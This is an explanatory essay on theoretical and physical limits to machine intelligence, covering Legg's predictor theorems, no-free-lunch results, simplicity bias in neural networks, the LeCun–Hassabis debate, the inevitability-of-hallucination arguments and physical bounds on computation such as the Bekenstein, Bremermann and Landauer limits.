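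A predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn to predict any infinite sequence generated by a program of up to n bits. Legg's version stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. It runs all the programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have printed more bits than the data contain, then predicts the next bit from one whose output matches the data. With enough data, only the programs that print forever can print that many bits, so the predictor stops making mistakes. For n = 1,000, the stored number takes at most about 1,021 bits. But no program can calculate this number for every n, because that would solve the halting problem. Legg therefore proved that these predictors exist without giving a way to build them.

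### A model with a trillion parameters

A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 16 trillion bits of weights, or two terabytes. The code that runs it is negligible in size by comparison. By Legg's theorem, there are sequences with complexity much above 16 trillion bits that the model can't learn. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it learns anything below that level, since two terabytes of coin tosses have the same complexity but predict nothing.

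The weights have to count as part of the predictor. They hold what training extracted from an enormous amount of text, and without them the program is a different predictor. So a trained model isn't a simple predictor with a low ceiling just because a few thousand lines of code define the network and its training. The theorem also applies to the untrained network together with its training procedure. If the two came to a million bits, there would be some sequence of about a million bits of complexity that they could never learn from scratch. But this doesn't limit what the network can do after it has been trained on the text.

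Neither limit applies to individual sequences. A program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless 0s, even if the first trillion bits are random. A short program that looks for the shortest repeating block learns every repeating sequence. If the sequence were a two-terabyte encyclopedia repeated forever, this program would stop making mistakes by the end of the second copy, though the encyclopedia is far more complex than the program.

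According to Legg, only sequences that are extremely slow to compute need a large predictor. One small, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the nth bit within 2^n steps. Given n bits of data, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts the next bit by copying the first program whose output matches the data. A sequence it cannot learn must take at least 2^n steps to reach its nth bit, for infinitely many values of n. The result also holds for bounds that grow even faster than 2^n, such as 2^(2^n).

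Legg's theorem is a poor argument for a ceiling on AI, because the only sequences that require a large predictor are ones nobody could ever compute very far. A tiny predictor can in principle learn all the others, but it is too slow to use. With 100 bits of data it needs about 6 × 10^60 steps, which would take a computer doing 10^18 steps a second about 10^35 years. A large trained model can make a useful guess in under a second, and from far less data. The theorem is about what a predictor eventually learns, so it doesn't account for how fast the predictor runs or how much data it needs.

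### Predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful

Legg also found a version of Gödel's theorem for predictors. Suppose F is a sound formal system that can express statements of the form "this predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n".

The proof follows Chaitin's. A short program can search F's proofs for one about any such predictor and print the predictor if it finds one. The program needs only the rules of F and the number n, and n itself takes only about log₂ n bits. If the search succeeded, this short program would print a predictor whose complexity must be greater than n − c, which is impossible for a large enough n.

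So above some value of n, F can't prove that any particular predictor learns everything up to complexity n, although such predictors exist. Legg put the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of F and programming language. He argued that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

AI developers already work that way, though for more ordinary reasons. The theorem concerns proofs about *every* sequence up to a given complexity, including those that are extremely slow to compute. Legg's paper also contains a proof that his small predictor learns every sequence that meets the 2^n limit, including anything a real computer could print at a reasonable rate. So mathematics can establish that a predictor is extremely general, but not that it learns every sequence in the class Legg had in mind.

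### No free lunch

Legg's sequences all come from programs. The "no free lunch" theorems drop that assumption and count every possibility equally. In the best-known version, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, all learning methods do equally well on unseen examples when we average over all possible problems.

For example, suppose a learner has to find a rule that takes two bits and returns one. It has seen that 00 gives 0 and 01 gives 1, and it must guess the answers for 10 and 11. Four rules fit what it has seen. Learner A guesses that the rule copies the second bit. Learner B guesses that the rule gives 1 if at least one bit is 1.

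| Rule that might be true | Answer for 10 | Answer for 11 | A's correct guesses | B's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the second bit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 if either bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 if the bits differ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 only for 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Every other pair of guesses also scores 4 out of 8, because for each unseen input half of the rules give 1 and half give 0. The same counting works for problems of any finite size. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which a function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. We learn that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and exactly one nineteenth of them map 0 to any given number in the range.

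Most people would guess that the function returns every number unchanged. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits the data, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, and it turns 0 into 9. The common advice to choose from a small family of rules, since a large family can fit anything, doesn't settle the matter here. There are 361 straight lines and also 361 curves of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which include this cubic. If the cubic is the true function, someone who chose the family of curves will do well and someone who chose straight lines will do badly.

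*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two scientists who choose from the same list of learning methods. One picks the method that has done best on data held back for testing, and the other picks the one that has done worst. Each scientist's procedure is itself a learning method, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the first scientist's conclusions.

We can't learn from past problems which rules are likely either, because that is another learning problem, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies to it. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature carries a fixed function on the numbers from 0 to 18 and survives a day only if it gives the right answer to that day's number. If the first population contains every possible function in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on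 the fourth, because selection can only strengthen a preference that was there at the start.

### Why the tie doesn't hold in practice

The no free lunch theorem averages over all rules evenly, which amounts to assuming that the unseen answers are coin tosses, so nobody can predict them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems are nothing like this. Almost all labels produced by coin tosses are incompressible, but a trained network can compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets well below their original size. This lets them reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that the labels came from coin tosses. In their view, such theorems should have no role in arguments about whether machine learning can be automated.

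Sterkenburg and the statistician Peter Grünwald defend learning methods in another way in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022). The theorems assume that a learning method takes in only data. Many standard methods also take in a model, a set of assumptions that the user supplies for the problem. We can't expect such a method to do well on every problem, but we can expect it to do about as well as its assumptions allow, and mathematicians can prove that some methods do.

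Ebtekar and colleagues agree that real data have structure, but ask what justifies expecting the next problem to have it too. The compressibility of past data is itself a pattern from experience, and the theorem casts doubt on extending it to new data. This is the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century and which no amount of data can solve.

Their answer is a version of Solomonoff induction that takes account of what the learner already has. The ideal predictor weighs short programs that can look things up in a store of background information, such as a snapshot of the web. They prove the following limit on how far it can fall behind any rival program:

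rival's advantage ≤ information the rival has about the data that isn't in the store + a constant

A rival that contains next year's football results will beat the ideal predictor at predicting them. But nobody can write such a rival on purpose, since no short program can create information about data it has no access to. The store also helps with Neth's worry about odd programming languages, because a program can look up any language that people use. The result doesn't guarantee good predictions, only that no realistic alternative would do much better, given unlimited computing time. That seems to be about the best reply to Hume anyone can give, and it applies to a predictor that no computer can run.

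### Do neural networks prefer simple patterns?

If the structure of real data explains why learning works, a successful learner should favour structured data. Goldblum and colleagues tested this on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They generated sequences from formulas that used only the number 2, the position i in the sequence, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i produces a sequence that starts 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 gave to sequences of 30 tokens fell exponentially as their complexity rose, much as it does for the Solomonoff predictor. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

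GPT-3 could have learned this preference from the large amount of text it was trained on, so the researchers also tested untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters. Each copy generated one sequence of ten bits. The researchers measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that gives the sequence when repeated, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. Only four of the 1,024 possible sequences score 1 or 2, so coin tosses would produce one of them about 0.4% of the time. The untrained networks produced these low-scoring sequences far more often, and the frequency fell exponentially as the score rose. Trained copies had an even stronger preference for simple sequences. A further test compared 100-bit sequences, with 100,000 samples each from trained networks, untrained networks and coin tosses. Both kinds of network again produced simpler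 sequences on average than coin tosses did.

A third experiment took tables of data, including records of airline delays and of clicks on adverts, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. These images have none of the shapes or edges that a vision network looks for, but a vision network learned to classify them well. The researchers explain this with a standard guarantee. If K is the compressed size of the trained network in bits and n is the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

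test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If a network trained on 20,000 examples compresses to 1,000 bits, then with 99% confidence its test error is at most about 13 percentage points above its training error. On tabular data, guarantees of this kind came close to the measured error. By a similar calculation, someone who uses 20,000 held-back examples to pick the best of 100 million models can expect the chosen model's score on those examples to be less than 3.4 points from its score on fresh data.

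This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. The formula assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, and it limits only the gap between training and test error. On random labels, a network that compresses well would fail on the training examples too. Its success on real labels depends on the data as well as on the network.

Other researchers have trained networks to imitate the ideal predictor directly. Ebtekar and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Jordi Grau-Moya and others ran random programs with a time limit and trained a network to predict the output, using no real data. In 2026 Aditya Cowsik and colleagues extended this by improving the program generator alongside the network. The networks in these studies did well on sequences they hadn't seen. Ebtekar and colleagues note that the training data can't explain all of this success, because many functions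 fit the same data but behave arbitrarily elsewhere. Some of it must come from a preference built into the network or the way it learns.

Neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions may come from the way parameters correspond to functions. In 2024 Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a wide network with randomly chosen parameters is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. So even a random search for parameters that fit the data tends to find a simple function.

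The evidence does not yet show that neural networks approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Repeating blocks and short arithmetic formulas are a small part of what short programs can do. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a limited amount of computation per token. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this keeps transformers from running many simple algorithms that would generalise well, and that they have trouble with simple recursive problems. Letting a model write out its reasoning gives it more computation steps. Nobody yet knows whether the preference extends to short programs in general.

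### Is any intelligence general?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly over what these limits mean for "general intelligence". LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. People think of themselves as general, he said, "but it's simply an illusion". Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

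LeCun has a counting argument for his view. If the eyes send the brain a million yes-or-no signals, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images. A pattern detector answers yes or no to each image, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible detectors. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them.

LeCun's argument is sound, but it shows that no physical object can be general in this sense, whether it is a brain or a computer. A device that could be set up as any detector would need one bit of memory for each possible image. Even with 100 signals instead of a million, that is about 10^30 bits. Nobody would want such a device, because nearly all of those detectors are patternless lists of answers, like the rules that dominate the average in the no-free-lunch theorem.

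Hassabis accepted the no-free-lunch point for practical systems, which have to specialise to some degree in the data they learn from. By "general" he meant that an architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks that brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He and LeCun therefore agree about the mathematics but disagree about what "general" should mean. LeCun's evidence was that people are bad at chess compared with computers. Hassabis answered that it is amazing people could invent chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

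LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They grant for the sake of argument that brains are roughly Turing machines, but reply that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. People feel that their intelligence is general, they argue, because they can't perceive their blind spots. LeCun made the same point to an audience in Delhi in February, saying that people can imagine only problems they can understand (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*).

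The paper then uses the no free lunch theorem to argue that AI should specialise, on the grounds that an algorithm does well by fitting its target problem. This doesn't follow from the theorem. Averaged evenly over all problems, a specialist does no better than any other algorithm. Over the problems that people actually have, the theorem doesn't show whether one broad system or many narrow ones will do better. The paper also argues that a system with a fixed amount of energy does better if it concentrates on fewer tasks. That is reasonable when tasks have nothing in common, but what a system learns from one task often helps with another. The paper acknowledges this but notes that tasks can also interfere with each other. Experiments are needed to tell which effect is stronger. The mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from ordinary public models that weren't built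 only for mathematics, which is some evidence against the paper's advice.

The paper instead proposes aiming for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Many people would call that artificial general intelligence. If it is, the dispute has no bearing on whether artificial general intelligence is possible. That same December, Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who proved that very general predictors must be complex, said that a "minimal" form of general AI could arrive as early as 2028.

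In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) formalizes LeCun's complaint, arguing that calling a system "general" is meaningless until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance and what resources are available. That is good advice. His stronger result is that a tiny change in how often the tasks come up can stop a system from counting as general. But if scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the probability to other tasks changes the average score by at most 0.01. A system near the pass mark can therefore lose the label even though its average performance hardly changes.

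### Must language models hallucinate?

A language model hallucinates when it makes up something false and presents it as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli were the first to argue that computability theory makes this unavoidable, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They treat the truth as a function that gives the right answer to each question, and count any answer that differs from the function's as a hallucination. They conclude that every model will hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver, because no model can learn every computable function.

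*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) contains the stronger theorem that some single choice of acceptable answers makes every possible model hallucinate on infinitely many questions.

1. Put all possible models in a list.
2. Assign infinitely many questions to each model, and no question to more than one.
3. For each question, let every answer be acceptable except the one that its assigned model gives.

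This proof uses the diagonal argument again. It defines the truth to contradict each model on that model's own questions, so every model is wrong about all of them. The proof is valid, but it gives no reason to think that the truth about medicine or history has this form.

If a model answers "I don't know" to a question, Step 3 makes that answer unacceptable, so the model counts as hallucinating even though it admitted ignorance. If we require instead that "I don't know" is always acceptable, the proof fails. A program that uses a calculator for arithmetic questions and answers "I don't know" to all others will never hallucinate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) likewise objects that a model may abstain. Like the earlier results on halting detectors, the theorems that remain show that a model that never makes a false claim must leave some questions unanswered.

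Even if we count abstaining as an error, a system can make infinitely many errors and still make them rarely. Someone who is wrong about every perfect square and right about every other whole number makes infinitely many mistakes, but is wrong about only 1,000 of the first million numbers. The second half of the 2025 paper's title refers to a result of this sort, that with enough good training data the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as we like.

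The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from a theorem by Xu and colleagues that models need outside help, such as a search engine or human checkers. Outside help may well reduce errors, but the theorem gives no reason to think so. A model with a search engine is still a program answering questions, so the same proof applies to it and, if mechanism is true, to the human checkers.

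Statistical results are more useful. In 2024 Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the real frequencies, must hallucinate at a rate at least as high as the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. A calibrated model has to give some probability to birthdays that weren't in its data, and since birthdays follow no pattern, it can't distinguish the true ones from the false.

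This result applies only to a model that generates statements without a prompt. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in this framework is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. A model can avoid such errors by giving up calibration, for example by repeating only statements from its training data.

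Kalai and colleagues extended the theory to models that answer prompts. They showed that even with error-free training data, the goal that developers set in the first stage of training would lead to errors. A model that produced only valid statements could be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so where telling them apart is hard, the model will make mistakes. They asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, a fact that appears in few places and can't be worked out from other facts. None gave the correct title or year. Unlike the diagonal argument, this theory predicts which questions models will have trouble with.

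Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model's answer as the result of a competition among its parts. He proves that when the parts compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can meet four requirements at once: reporting truthfully what the parts know, adding no confidence that they don't justify, using every relevant part, and giving the best answer that their knowledge allows. Despite the paper's title, he stresses that this doesn't prove that every model or every query must fail. He uses "hallucination" to mean unjustified confidence, which can accompany a correct answer.

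His example is a question about how trade talks between two countries ended. The model has information that the talks took place and about what one side wanted, but not about the outcome. It could reply only that it doesn't know the outcome, which is true but leaves out the information it has. It could make up an outcome, such as a 15% tariff cut. Or it could give the information it has and say that it doesn't include the outcome, which is honest but may disappoint the person asking.

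For most purposes the last reply is the best, and nothing in computability theory prevents a model from giving it. It is hard to produce because the model has to detect when it lacks the answer, and Karpowicz notes that training and human preferences both favour a complete story. He suggests that the choice should depend on the use, with a medical system leaning towards caution and a writing tool allowing more invention.

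## The Bekenstein bound and other physical limits on computing

The theorems so far don't account for a machine's size or speed. Turing's machines have endless tape, and one of Legg's predictors could take 10^35 years to make a single guess. Physics sets limits on the memory, speed and energy use of any machine people could build. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, lists several of these limits and argues that they apply to every agent, "regardless of whether their intelligence is evolved or engineered". *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) argues that no future kind of hardware will overcome them. Both claims are reasonable, but a limit matters only if something is likely to reach it. Raye also accepts that intelligence could go far beyond the human level, and the formulas show roughly how far.

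### Lowering a box into a black hole

The Bekenstein bound applies to any object with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R. Its entropy S can be at most

S ≤ 2πkRE / ħc

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements an object could have without looking any different on a large scale. Dividing it by k ln 2 converts it to bits. The energy includes the object's mass, through E = mc², so for m kilograms and a radius of R metres:

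maximum information ≈ 2.6 × 10^43 × m × R bits

Bekenstein arrived at this bound through a puzzle about black holes. The second law of thermodynamics is that total entropy never falls, but if someone drops a box of hot gas into a black hole, the gas's entropy disappears from outside view. In 1972, Bekenstein proposed that a black hole has entropy proportional to its surface area, and that this entropy grows by at least enough to make up the loss. Stephen Hawking's work in 1974 fixed the exact amount as 4πkGM²/(ħc) for a black hole of mass M, where G is the gravitational constant.

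The most severe test of the law is to add a lot of entropy but very little energy to the black hole. Bousso (2018) explains how in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*.

1. Lower a box of radius R and energy E slowly towards the hole on a rope. The descending box can drive a winch, so much of its energy stays outside.
2. The centre of the box can get no closer to the hole's surface than R, because by then the bottom of the box is touching it. At that point the energy left in the box is E × R/2r, where r = 2GM/c² is the radius of the hole.
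3. Let go. The hole gains that much energy, and its entropy rises by 2πkRE/ħc.
4. The box's own entropy has vanished from outside. If the total hasn't fallen, the box contained no more than 2πkRE/ħc.

M and G both cancel, so the result is about the box alone, even if there is no black hole anywhere near it.

Physicists argued about this for two decades. William Unruh and Robert Wald objected that radiation near the hole would push the box upwards, protecting the second law without any limit on the box's contents. Others offered counterexamples, such as certain quantum fields in a small cavity that have less energy than empty space, which would make the maximum entropy negative. Bekenstein (2008), in *Bekenstein bound*, answers that E must include the walls of the cavity, whose mass more than makes up the difference. A harder case was a universe with a huge number of kinds of particle, where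 not knowing which kind was in the box would add entropy without adding energy.

### What Casini proved

Much of the trouble was that nobody had defined S, E and R precisely. In quantum theory a particle has no sharp edge, and even an empty region has entropy, because the fluctuations inside it are correlated with those outside. That entropy is infinite. Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, therefore counts only what the object adds:

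- ΔS is the entropy of the region with the object in it, minus the entropy of the same region when empty.
- ΔK takes the place of 2πRE/ħc. K is a quantity defined by writing the state of the empty region, ρ₀, as e^(−K) divided by a constant. ΔK is the average value of K with the object present, minus its average when the region is empty.

In simple cases K is a weighted sum of the energy in the region, with more weight on energy further from the boundary. For an object well inside one half of space, at a distance R from the dividing plane, ΔK is about 2πRE/ħc, as in Bekenstein's formula.

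The proof compares ρ₀ with ρ, the state of the region with the object in it. The relative entropy of ρ and ρ₀ measures how well any measurement could tell them apart. It equals ΔK − ΔS and is never negative, so ΔS ≤ ΔK. Extra kinds of particle don't violate the bound, because they raise the entropy of the empty region too, and the difference ΔS levels off.

Casini's version holds where gravity is too weak to bend space noticeably, which covers brains and computers. But for regions of most shapes, ΔK isn't simply a size times an energy. Casini also concluded that the bound puts no new constraint on matter, since it follows from existing quantum theory. This derivation makes the bound more secure, because it no longer depends on a thought experiment with a rope.

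The Bekenstein bound limits entropy, but that doesn't automatically make it a limit on every kind of information. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the broader reading "folklore rather than established fact". They studied messages sent to an accelerating receiver who can observe only part of space. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound. "Zero-bits", a weaker resource useful for checking whether a quantum state is the expected one, could exceed it unless the sender's space and energy were also limited. This exception doesn't help with computer memory, which has to store and return ordinary bits.

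### Brains, memory cards and data centres

An adult brain weighs about 1.5 kg and would fit into a sphere with a radius of about 6.7 cm. Its Bekenstein bound is 2.6 × 10^43 × 1.5 × 0.067, or about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

For comparison, we can estimate what a brain stores from the capacity of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues measured synapses in rat brain tissue and estimated that each could hold about 4.7 bits. A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which gives 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 bits, or 60 to 600 terabytes. This is a rough figure, since brains may also store information in other ways.

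A fingernail-sized one-terabyte memory card weighs about a quarter of a gram. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 AI chips that data centres were using in 2026, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory. The data centre in the last row is hypothetical, with a mass of 100,000 tonnes and ten exabytes (10^19 bytes) of storage.

| Object | Mass | Radius | Bekenstein bound (bits) | Estimated storage (bits) | Bound ÷ storage |
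|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 0.25 g | 9 mm | 6 × 10^37 | 8 × 10^12 | about 10^25 |
| Human brain | 1.5 kg | 6.7 cm | 2.6 × 10^42 | 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 | about 10^27 |
| AI rack | 1,400 kg | 1.3 m | 5 × 10^46 | 1 × 10^14 | about 10^32 |
| Data centre | 100,000 tonnes | 200 m | 5 × 10^53 | 8 × 10^19 | about 10^34 |

Even if the storage estimates were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the gap in every row would still be more than 20 orders of magnitude.

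The bound is also far too high to be a useful target, because only black holes reach it. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10^25 atoms, so it could hold 10^25 bits at one bit per atom. A kilogram of memory cards holds about 3 × 10^16 bits, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of about 300 million, much less than the table suggests. Scientific American's *Information in the Holographic Universe*, which Bekenstein wrote in 2003, gives a still larger figure of 10^66 bits for a device one centimetre across. That figure comes from a related limit based on surface area, and a device that reached it would be a black hole with more than half the mass of the Earth.

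The bound does establish that every real computer has a finite number of possible states, whereas Turing's theorem assumes a machine with unlimited memory.

### How fast matter can compute

In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined E = mc² with quantum theory and argued that matter can process at most E/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, that is 9 × 10^16 joules divided by 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second.

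Margolus and Levitin gave this kind of limit a more rigorous basis in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998). To compute, a system has to change into a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the one before. They proved that this change takes at least h/(4E), where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level.

1. A quantum state is a combination of parts with definite energies. Over a time t, the part with energy Eₙ turns through an angle of Eₙt/ħ, like the hand of a clock.
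2. The overlap between the new state and the old one is the average of all these hands, each counted by its share pₙ of the state. The two states are fully distinguishable when the average is zero.
3. For any angle x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Averaged over all the parts, this limits how quickly the cosines can cancel. If the overlap is zero, the average cosine and the average sine are both zero, so 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h.
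4. Therefore t ≥ h/4E.

A system can flip between two states up to 4E/h times a second, but it can move through a long series of different states only half as fast, at 2E/h. One joule therefore allows at most about 3 × 10^33 steps per second through such a series. Ordinary electronics is far below this limit because each logic gate moves millions of electrons, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025). The same paper reports that some steps in photosynthesis reach the limit.

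Energy alone does not limit computing speed, contrary to a popular claim. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, designed a quantum computer whose speed relative to its energy has no maximum. Its state is a combination of many stages of the calculation at once, which all move forward together. It can run through any number of logical steps while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. But the design needs an extra quantum bit for every step, so a faster version is also larger. Jordan concluded that a real speed limit needs further assumptions, such as a maximum density of information and a maximum signal speed, both of which exist in known physics.

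*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) models how AI might improve itself, with a Bekenstein-type cap on memory and a Bremermann-type cap on speed. Such caps rule out endless exponential growth in a machine of fixed mass, but they are far above what current hardware reaches. The AI rack does roughly 10^18 low-precision arithmetic operations per second. At the limit of 4E/h, its 1,400 kg could do about 8 × 10^53 steps per second, more than 100 doublings above its current speed.

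### The cost of erasing a bit

The other well-known limit concerns heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release energy of at least

kT ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins. Erasing turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The laws of motion never merge two states in this way, so the difference between them has to go somewhere else, usually into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

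At body temperature, 310 K, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase up to about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Its synapses pass on perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 signals a second, so the brain uses as much energy per signal as the minimum needed to erase 7 million to 70 million bits. Raye argues that human brain tissue "converges on physical limits", but these figures suggest that its energy use does not. However, one signal may involve more than one erased bit, and some of the brain's power goes on keeping cells alive.

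Chips waste energy on a similar scale. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), the best logic gates typically give off 10^5 times the Landauer minimum as heat. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) argues that a more realistic floor for present technology is the energy a transistor needs to charge and discharge its own capacitance. For example, charging one femtofarad to 0.7 volts takes about 5 × 10^-16 joules, which is 170,000 times the Landauer minimum at room temperature.

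Landauer's rule applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing. So in principle, a calculation has no minimum energy requirement. But a computer would have to work infinitely slowly to reach even the Landauer minimum. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that the system must stay in equilibrium throughout, so any computation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy than that minimum.

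Developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so this example assumes a round figure of 10^27 arithmetic operations. That is a hundred times the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. At peak efficiency, the rack draws 120 kilowatts to perform 10^18 operations a second, so the run would use 33 gigawatt-hours, as much as about 3,000 American homes use in a year. If each operation has to overwrite 300 bits, the Landauer minimum for the run is about 240 kilowatt-hours, about what one home uses in eight days.

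### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

The physicist Seth Lloyd worked out what happens if every limit applies at once. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), imagines a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre that turns all its mass into energy for computing. It does 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second and stores about 2 × 10^31 bits. The Bekenstein bound for an object of that mass and size is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits, so a detailed count of the possible states gives 10^11 times less than the bound. (The count treats the contents as pure light, and other particles would add only slightly to it.)

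The contents of Lloyd's hypothetical computer would be at about 600 million kelvins, and he compares a typical state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in 10^10 operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

Lloyd also considered squeezing the kilogram until it became a black hole. It would still do 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second but could store only 4 × 10^16 bits, which matches Bekenstein's formula for such a small radius. It would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. A less extreme version stores one bit on each nucleus of ordinary matter and does about 10^40 operations per second. That is 10^22 times as fast as the AI rack, which weighs 1,400 times as much.

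### What stops engineers first

Heat is the first problem. The rack is about the size of a wardrobe and gives off 120 kilowatts of heat, as much as 50 electric kettles boiling continuously. Markov (2014) writes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it was too awkward to cool. Chip designers turned to putting several slower processors on one chip, and they had to leave some transistors switched off at any given time.

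The speed of light also limits large machines. A chip running at 3 GHz takes a third of a nanosecond per step, in which light travels 10 cm. Light needs about 4,000 such steps to cross a data centre 400 metres wide. So a large machine has to split its work into parts that can run for a while without exchanging data, and some calculations don't split well. Sending signals also takes energy. Markov reports that wires and the circuits that boost signals along them used 30–60% of the energy in ordinary chips.

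Computing also needs electricity, and Markov points out that power stations take time to build. At the Landauer minimum, a one-gigawatt data centre could erase about 3 × 10^29 bits per second. Real data centres fall short of that by a factor of about 100,000, so in practice a limit on power is a limit on computing.

Engineering limits tend to move. By the standard formula for how sharply a lens can focus, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres can't print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Chipmakers used it for chip generations labelled 45 down to 22 nanometres by distorting the pattern in advance so that the blurred image came out right. Markov also saw room for circuits that run at lower voltages and use up to 100 times less energy, but run more slowly. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats Landauer-scale limits as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current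 hardware", and that seems the right way to use all the limits in this area.

### What the limits forbid

Physical limits do make some computations infeasible, most clearly trying every possibility when there are very many. Suppose a tester wants to check a circuit's output for every combination of 309 inputs, each 0 or 1. There are 2^309 combinations, or about 10^93. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit and testing one combination with each bit it processed, would test 8 × 10^74 per second and need about 41 billion years, three times the age of the universe. Each further input doubles the time, so a computer twice as fast could handle only one more input in the same time.

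A quantum computer using a method Lov Grover published in 1996 could find a faulty combination in about the square root of that number of steps, or 3 × 10^46. That would put 309 inputs within reach of a physically ideal machine, but 618 inputs would be as infeasible for it as 309 are for an ordinary one.

Yet engineers already know how to check some circuits of this size. A circuit that adds two 154-digit binary numbers and an initial carry has 309 inputs. It can be built from 154 identical stages, each of which adds one digit from each number and a carry from the stage before. Each stage has three inputs and therefore eight cases, so checking them all takes 1,232 tests, and a short argument then shows that the whole circuit is correct. These tests take a few microseconds of computing, whereas trying every possible input to the whole circuit would take a planet-sized computer. Bremermann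 similarly concluded in 1962 that progress on such problems would have to come from refinements and tricks rather than more computing.

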